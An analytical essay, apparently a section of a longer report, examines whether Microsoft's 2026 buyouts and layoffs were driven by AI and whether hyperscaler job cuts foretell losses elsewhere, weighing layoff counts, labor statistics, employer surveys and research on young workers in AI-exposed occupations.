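Microsoft might well have cut jobs at Xbox even if it had no interest in AI, because its gaming revenue fell 7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10% in the second. Reuters' *Microsoft to cut 4,800 jobs, overhaul Xbox unit* (2026) reports that Xbox accounted for 1,600 of the jobs cut on 6 July and that its restructuring will eliminate 3,200 in total.

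The commercial cuts had more to do with AI. Coleman told staff that the cuts built on the launch of Microsoft Frontier Company, an organization that will place 6,000 engineers and industry experts with customers to help them adopt AI. Microsoft apparently wanted fewer people in some traditional sales and consulting roles and more who could build AI systems at customers' sites. This kind of shift can eliminate jobs because of AI even if AI does none of the work.

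Coleman wrote that the roles cut in July "are not being replaced by AI", but added that AI could now automate some everyday tasks. Like Zuckerberg, she had an obvious reason to reassure employees. Her denial also covers only replacement and does not mention the people who had taken the buyout.

### A second and much larger offer

The April program was supposed to be a one-time offer, but on 26 October Microsoft announced another with different rules. The Voluntary Exit Offer is open to about 60,000 people in the US, UK, Canada and India, about 27% of the workforce. It has no age requirement and extends to level 70, which includes vice presidents. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* that US employees have until that date to decide, and that those who accept will leave on 31 December.

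Microsoft expects fewer than 5% of the roughly 60,000 eligible employees, or under 3,000 people, to accept its voluntary exit offer. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, calculated that 18,000 would leave if the same share accepted as in the spring program. That seems unlikely, because the spring offer had better terms and went to people closer to retirement.

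Microsoft chose the teams this time, so the October offer is better evidence of its priorities. A source told Reuters that the offer covers Copilot, "AI experiences", finance, human resources, Xbox and Windows, but not marketing, security or the commercial business (John, 2026, *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*). Microsoft does not seem to have chosen teams by how well AI can do their jobs. AI can help with finance and human resources, but it can also write marketing copy, and marketing is excluded. Nor was Microsoft simply protecting its AI staff, since the offer includes the Copilot teams it had spared from the March hiring freeze.

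### What the rule of 70 suggests

If AI had already taken over certain jobs, the April rule would have been a poor way to remove the people in them. A 30-year-old whose work a chatbot now did could not apply, but a 55-year-old engineer with 25 years' experience could, even if nobody else understood the systems they maintained. GeekWire reported warnings that Microsoft risked losing such people. Microsoft also couldn't know in advance which jobs would become vacant.

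This is good but not conclusive evidence against direct replacement. If AI tools had made everyone at Microsoft slightly faster, the company could have let any 2,600 people go and divided their work among the rest. A buyout would then have been a humane way to use the time saved. The Next Web suggests that AI could automate 40% of the coordination and reporting in a senior program manager's job. The figure is hypothetical, and the article gives no evidence that program managers were more likely than others to qualify for the buyout or accept it.

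The eligibility rule fits pandemic over-hiring even worse. Someone who joined Microsoft in spring 2021 had five years' service at the time of the offer and had to be 65 to qualify, so almost everyone hired during the boom was too young. Microsoft could still have had a surplus and preferred to reduce it by buying out older employees and promoting younger ones, but a company trying to undo its hiring from 2020 to 2022 would probably not start with people it hired in 2008. Microsoft's headcount has had little net growth since 2022, which does not settle the question.

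Cost explains the rule better. Long-serving employees tend to be expensive, and Domenique Camacho Moran, an employment lawyer whom Munis interviewed, thinks Microsoft concluded that its people were doing necessary jobs "maybe at prices that are too high". That would be a reason to replace a veteran with someone cheaper or to spread the work among colleagues. But Moran was speaking as an outsider, and the rule excluded everyone above level 67, presumably the highest-paid employees.

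It is harder to test whether Microsoft offered the buyouts because it expected AI agents to take over much of its work, since a company with that expectation could reasonably begin by asking for volunteers. Hood's forecast of fewer employees but double-digit revenue growth in the new fiscal year is compatible with this explanation, because Microsoft might have planned to use AI to increase revenue per employee. But its revenue had also grown much faster than its headcount in the three years before the buyouts, and a company that rents out computing power can increase sales by opening data centers without hiring in proportion.

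### Did Microsoft need the money?

Microsoft would save $0.8–1.3 billion a year from 2,600 buyout departures if each employee cost it $300,000 to $500,000 a year, the range used earlier for Meta. That is 0.4% to 0.7% of the $190 billion that Hood forecast for capex in 2026. Adding the July layoffs raises the saving to $2.2–3.7 billion, still less than 2%. These figures assume that Microsoft leaves all the jobs empty. Even if the buyouts had cost the full $900 million, the savings would have covered that within about 14 months.

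Microsoft was under less financial pressure than Meta. Its free cash flow was $15.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $19.6 billion in the second, and Hood expected it to remain positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027. Microsoft also returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in the year to June 2026, over 30 times what the buyouts save. The Next Web wrote that the company "can afford both" its staff and its data centers.

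Profit margins better support the case for a budget trade-off. In the first quarter of 2026, AI spending pushed Microsoft's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products) down to 68%. Its operating margin still rose slightly, to 46%, because operating expenses such as research, marketing and administration grew only 9% while revenue grew 18%. A shrinking headcount helps keep those expenses down. According to Millward, analysts at the bank KeyBanc said Microsoft made the October offer to preserve its margins as infrastructure costs rose.

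This is probably the best explanation of the April program too, but it is an inference. Microsoft had cut jobs to save money long before its AI spending rose sharply, including 18,000 in 2014. Without AI, it would have had higher gross margins and less need to cut costs, but it might still have offered buyouts to long-serving employees.

### Why the evidence about Meta does not settle the question

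Nothing has come out about Microsoft that is comparable to Zuckerberg's remarks about computing costs or the documents on Meta's Project OT. Microsoft's executives have talked about speed and simplicity, but no published document shows how they chose the rule of 70 or how many departures they wanted. Microsoft may have had a similar project, but Project OT is not evidence that it did.

The companies also spend on AI for different reasons. Microsoft rents much of its computing capacity to customers, who had committed to $627 billion of future purchases by the end of March, and Hood said demand exceeded supply. Meta builds mainly for its own products and has to earn the money back through advertising. Each dollar of capital spending therefore puts less pressure on Microsoft's payroll than on Meta's, so Microsoft's comfortable cash flow is not evidence that Meta's trade-off was a pretext. The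 rule of 70 is evidence only about Microsoft, because Meta's managers decided whom to dismiss.

The most useful fact to know would be whether Microsoft refilled the vacated jobs. In April it had not said whether it would, according to a trade article reposted on longform.social, and it does not appear to have said since. Total headcount doesn't show this, because it also reflects layoffs and hiring elsewhere. If Microsoft has hired younger people into the same jobs at lower pay, it was cutting costs and AI was not doing the work. If it has left the jobs empty, AI may be doing part of the work, or the jobs may not have been needed.

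## Whether the cuts foretell job losses at other employers

Eight days after the two announcements, Fortune published an essay by Valerie Capers Workman, a former vice president of people at Tesla. In *Tesla’s former HR chief*, Workman (2026) argues that most workers are drawing the wrong lesson from the cuts. The "false premise" in the essay's full title is that cuts at hyperscalers preview what will happen to every white-collar job. She does not say that AI was irrelevant, but she writes that Microsoft offered its buyouts because it was choosing to speed up AI infrastructure spending "over maintaining headcount", which is a budget trade-off.

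Workman calls the headlines "half right". She expects software that records keystrokes and tracks employees' use of AI to spread to ordinary workplaces, because any mid-sized company can already license it. She doesn't say which half she rejects, but evidently means the job losses. She predicts that over the next five years most professionals will work with AI tools that do routine research, first drafts and basic analysis. Like Droege, who predicted there would be no employment "apocalypse", she thinks the fear is greater than the disruption so far.

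She gives two reasons why hyperscalers are unusual. First, the four companies have about $650 billion of 2026 capex to offset. Second, they operate at a scale that makes automation worthwhile. Meta has 3.5 billion monthly users, so automating one workflow there affects nearly half the world's population.

Workman does not calculate the effect of scale, but a hypothetical example can show it. Suppose software that answers billing questions costs $10 million to build and can do a tenth of the work. A company with 1,000 people on that work, each costing $80,000 a year, could save $8 million a year and recover the cost in 15 months. A regional bank with 20 such people could save only $160,000 a year, so it would not build the software.

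### How many Americans work for a hyperscaler?

Workman, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, says that more than 80% of US workers are employed by companies that are not hyperscalers. That is true, but the actual share is far above 80%.

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, employ less than 2% of US workers. US employers made 5.365 million hires in October, equal to 3.4% of employment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). That implies about 158 million jobs. Microsoft has about 125,000 US employees. Meta had 78,865 employees worldwide at the end of 2025, and the annual reports of Amazon and Alphabet give about 1.56 million and 183,000 worldwide at the end of 2024. Even if all the Meta, Amazon and Alphabet employees worked in the United States, the four companies would have about 1.9 million US employees, or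 1.2% of the total.

The hyperscalers' share of white-collar jobs could be higher than their share of all jobs. But it would still be under 4% even if only 50 million of the 158 million jobs were white-collar and every hyperscaler employee had one of them. The true figure is lower because many Amazon employees work in warehouses.

The corrected number helps Workman show that the cuts themselves barely affect the labor market. The roughly 10,600 people who left Meta and Microsoft through the April measures, some of them outside the country, equal about 0.6% of the 1.7 million layoffs and discharges that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counted in July alone. But the number doesn't help her show that the cuts are a poor predictor of job losses elsewhere, because the first companies to adopt a technology usually employ a small share of the workforce, and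 others may still follow them.

### Does size protect other employers?

Workman's argument is most convincing if the hyperscalers were making a budget trade-off, because an employer such as a school district has no data centers to pay for. But the pressure extends somewhat beyond the four companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *It might feel like layoffs are soaring. They’re not*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that Uber, like Meta, has effectively said it is spending so much on AI that it must cut back elsewhere. Most employers are probably not in that position. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) describes AI investments as generally modest among businesses in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's annual regional survey.

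Her argument is much weaker if AI can replace workers. The regional bank could not afford to build the billing software, but it could buy it from a vendor. If the vendor builds it once and sells it to 5,000 banks, each bank's share of the cost is only $2,000. Workman herself says access to AI tools is "increasingly easy and inexpensive", though she concludes only that workers have more opportunities. The low prices also give employers more opportunities to manage with fewer people. Much of the hyperscalers' capital spending makes this easier, because companies like Microsoft rent out the computing power that other firms' AI tools run on.

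Meta's hopes for AI rested partly on tools that smaller employers can also buy. Zuckerberg said the executives who planned Meta's restructuring had been too optimistic about tools like Claude Code, and a company with 50 programmers could overestimate them in the same way.

Larger US employers were more likely to use AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Census Bureau research found that 18% of firms were using it, but the share was 32% when weighted by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

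Small firms may also respond differently. If AI saves each of a firm's 10 employees 5% of their time, it saves half a job's worth of work. That isn't enough to eliminate a full-time position, but the firm can put off hiring an eleventh person. The effects of cheap AI tools may therefore appear in hiring as well as in layoffs.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which companies pay to help their laid-off employees find work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reasons employers give. The table takes its totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and its AI figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

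| Period | Announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |

The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by 160% in a year. AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled, partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Government cuts, for example, fell by 92%. If the overall total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

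November's figures seem to weaken Workman's argument, because many of the employers citing AI were not technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor. Consumer products companies announced 16,807. One of them, Procter & Gamble, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one of its reasons. The AI explanation has clearly spread beyond the hyperscalers, although Allstate and Procter & Gamble are also large companies.

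But the monthly count depends heavily on a few large announcements. Cuts citing AI rose almost seventeenfold between October and November, and AI's ability to replace workers could not have improved that much in a month. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose to 15,790 in November from 1,380 a year earlier. The company's plan probably accounts for most of that increase. If Challenger also attributed the whole plan to AI, most of November's AI-related cuts are ones that a single company intends to make over the next four years.

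### Why stated reasons cannot measure causes

Challenger relies on the reasons that employers themselves give, so its figures cannot establish why a company really cut jobs, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. The count can group replacement, expected replacement, budget trade-offs and AI washing under the same heading.

At Meta, the apparent cause of the layoffs depends on which statement one uses. Gale's memo mentioned "other investments", Zuckerberg blamed the cost of computing, and the internal plan relied on AI agents. Accurately recording any one of these would not establish what caused the layoffs.

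Even an honest executive might not know how many of the jobs the company would have kept without AI. The count also misses companies that need fewer people because of AI but shrink by not replacing those who leave, since they announce no layoffs. It could therefore be too high or too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

By contrast, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reported in July that only 1% of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey named AI or automation as the main reason. Many would not know if AI was the reason, especially if their manager had told them only that the company was restructuring.

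The 1% and Challenger's 21% conflict less than they seem to, because the 21% is a share of a small and unusual group of layoffs. At July's official rate of 1.7 million a month, US employers would have laid off nearly 19 million people in the first 11 months of 2026. All the cuts Challenger counted equal less than 4% of that total, and the 142,393 for which employers cited AI equal about 0.8%. The comparison is rough because announced cuts do not always take place.

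### Layoff rates and employer surveys

US layoffs are low overall. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that employers laid off or discharged 1% of their workers in October, a rate near historic lows. The Washington Post calculated an average of 1.75 million layoffs a month in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.72 million in March 2019, when the workforce was smaller.

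This is strong evidence against mass replacement so far but weak evidence about particular industries, because even 142,000 extra layoffs could be hard to detect among 19 million. In the information industry, which includes many software developers, layoffs had risen markedly by May. Matthew Martin, an economist at Oxford Economics, told the Post that hiring there had risen too, leaving the net change close to zero. He thinks technology companies may be replacing some workers with others who have different skills, which resembles Meta's hiring of AI researchers while it cut other staff.

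Surveys of employers also find few layoffs due to AI. In an analysis of Census Bureau surveys that the Post described, more than 95% of businesses using AI said it had not changed the size of their staff. Among the rest, increases were more common than decreases. However, these results measure shares of businesses rather than shares of jobs. If every business counts equally, Meta's 8,000 layoffs count the same as one layoff at a small business, so the surveys can easily miss a change at large employers.

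The New York Fed's survey has followed the same region through three years of rapid growth in AI adoption. More than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers now use AI, up from 40% and 26% in 2025. Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* quotes the bank's finding that layoffs "have remained uncommon" and that firms mostly respond to AI by retraining employees. Some have reduced hiring because of AI, while others have hired people to help them use it.

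The previous year's survey gives reason not to rely on what managers expect. Fortune editor Jason Ma reported in *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (2025) that 1% of service firms had laid people off because of AI and 13% expected to in the coming months. Since layoffs were still uncommon a year later, many of those firms probably did not follow through. Meta's leaders also expected more from AI than they got, but they went ahead with the first round of cuts.

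Some evidence points the other way. The Federal Reserve's October report on regional conditions found that AI was starting to eliminate jobs in five of the Fed's 12 districts, according to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026). Such reports rely on conversations with local businesses, so they may show a change before the statistics do, but they cannot show how many jobs it involves.

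### Fewer jobs without layoffs

Suppose a company has 100 employees and each year replaces the 20 who leave. If AI takes over the work of five people, the company can hire 15 replacements instead of 20. Its headcount falls by only 5%, with no layoffs, but it has 25% fewer openings. This mostly hurts people who never worked there, including recent graduates. Meta's 6,000 closed roles had the same effect.

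Small changes in hiring can outweigh the layoffs that make the news. In an economy with 158 million jobs, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the monthly hiring rate means about 158,000 fewer hires a month, which is more than all the job cuts employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

Hiring is weak. Guy Berger of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, told the Post that weak hiring was "the biggest problem", while layoffs were "not a problem at all". In November US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, although unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

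But weak hiring can have causes other than AI. Only 2.1% of workers quit in October, and when fewer people quit, employers have fewer vacancies to fill. Irwin also found that job openings rose that month by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. These fields seem to be among the most vulnerable to AI, and their combined increase was larger than the increase for the whole economy. Openings don't always lead to hires, and one month is too short to show a trend, but we would expect openings in these fields to fall if AI were rapidly reducing the demand for white-collar workers.

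### Young workers in exposed occupations

A better test is to compare hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in occupations where it cannot. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen made this comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could help with.

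They found no widespread job displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

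The gap came from hiring. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, by at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs. If companies had been dismissing them because of AI, we would expect the reverse. The employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so it can't be only the effect of a few hyperscalers. This is a problem for Workman's reassurance. But their sample contains mostly larger firms and few with under 10 employees, so it provides little evidence about the smallest employers on her list.

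Whether AI caused the gap is less clear, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they have not estimated a causal effect. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. In one version of the analysis, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation went to college reduces this to 9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also be hurting them because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

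*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed and unexposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly in the pandemic, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes higher rates a less likely explanation.

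*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for the same slowdown in a monthly government survey of households. Each month, about 2.7% of the young people in the relevant group moved from not working into the most exposed jobs, and this rate hardly changed relative to the rate for workers aged 30 to 49. But the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of more than a quarter in the rate at which young people enter these jobs, and it leaves out those who move from one job to another. The result is a reason to doubt the size of the gap in the ADP data, but not enough to dismiss the gap.

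There is less evidence that AI-exposed workers are losing jobs they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed college graduates in California, but their own data do not show this pattern nationally. However, their data end in June, before much stronger models came out in the autumn. So far, the evidence from other employers points more to reduced hiring, like Meta's closing of 6,000 open roles, than to layoffs like its dismissal of 8,000 people.
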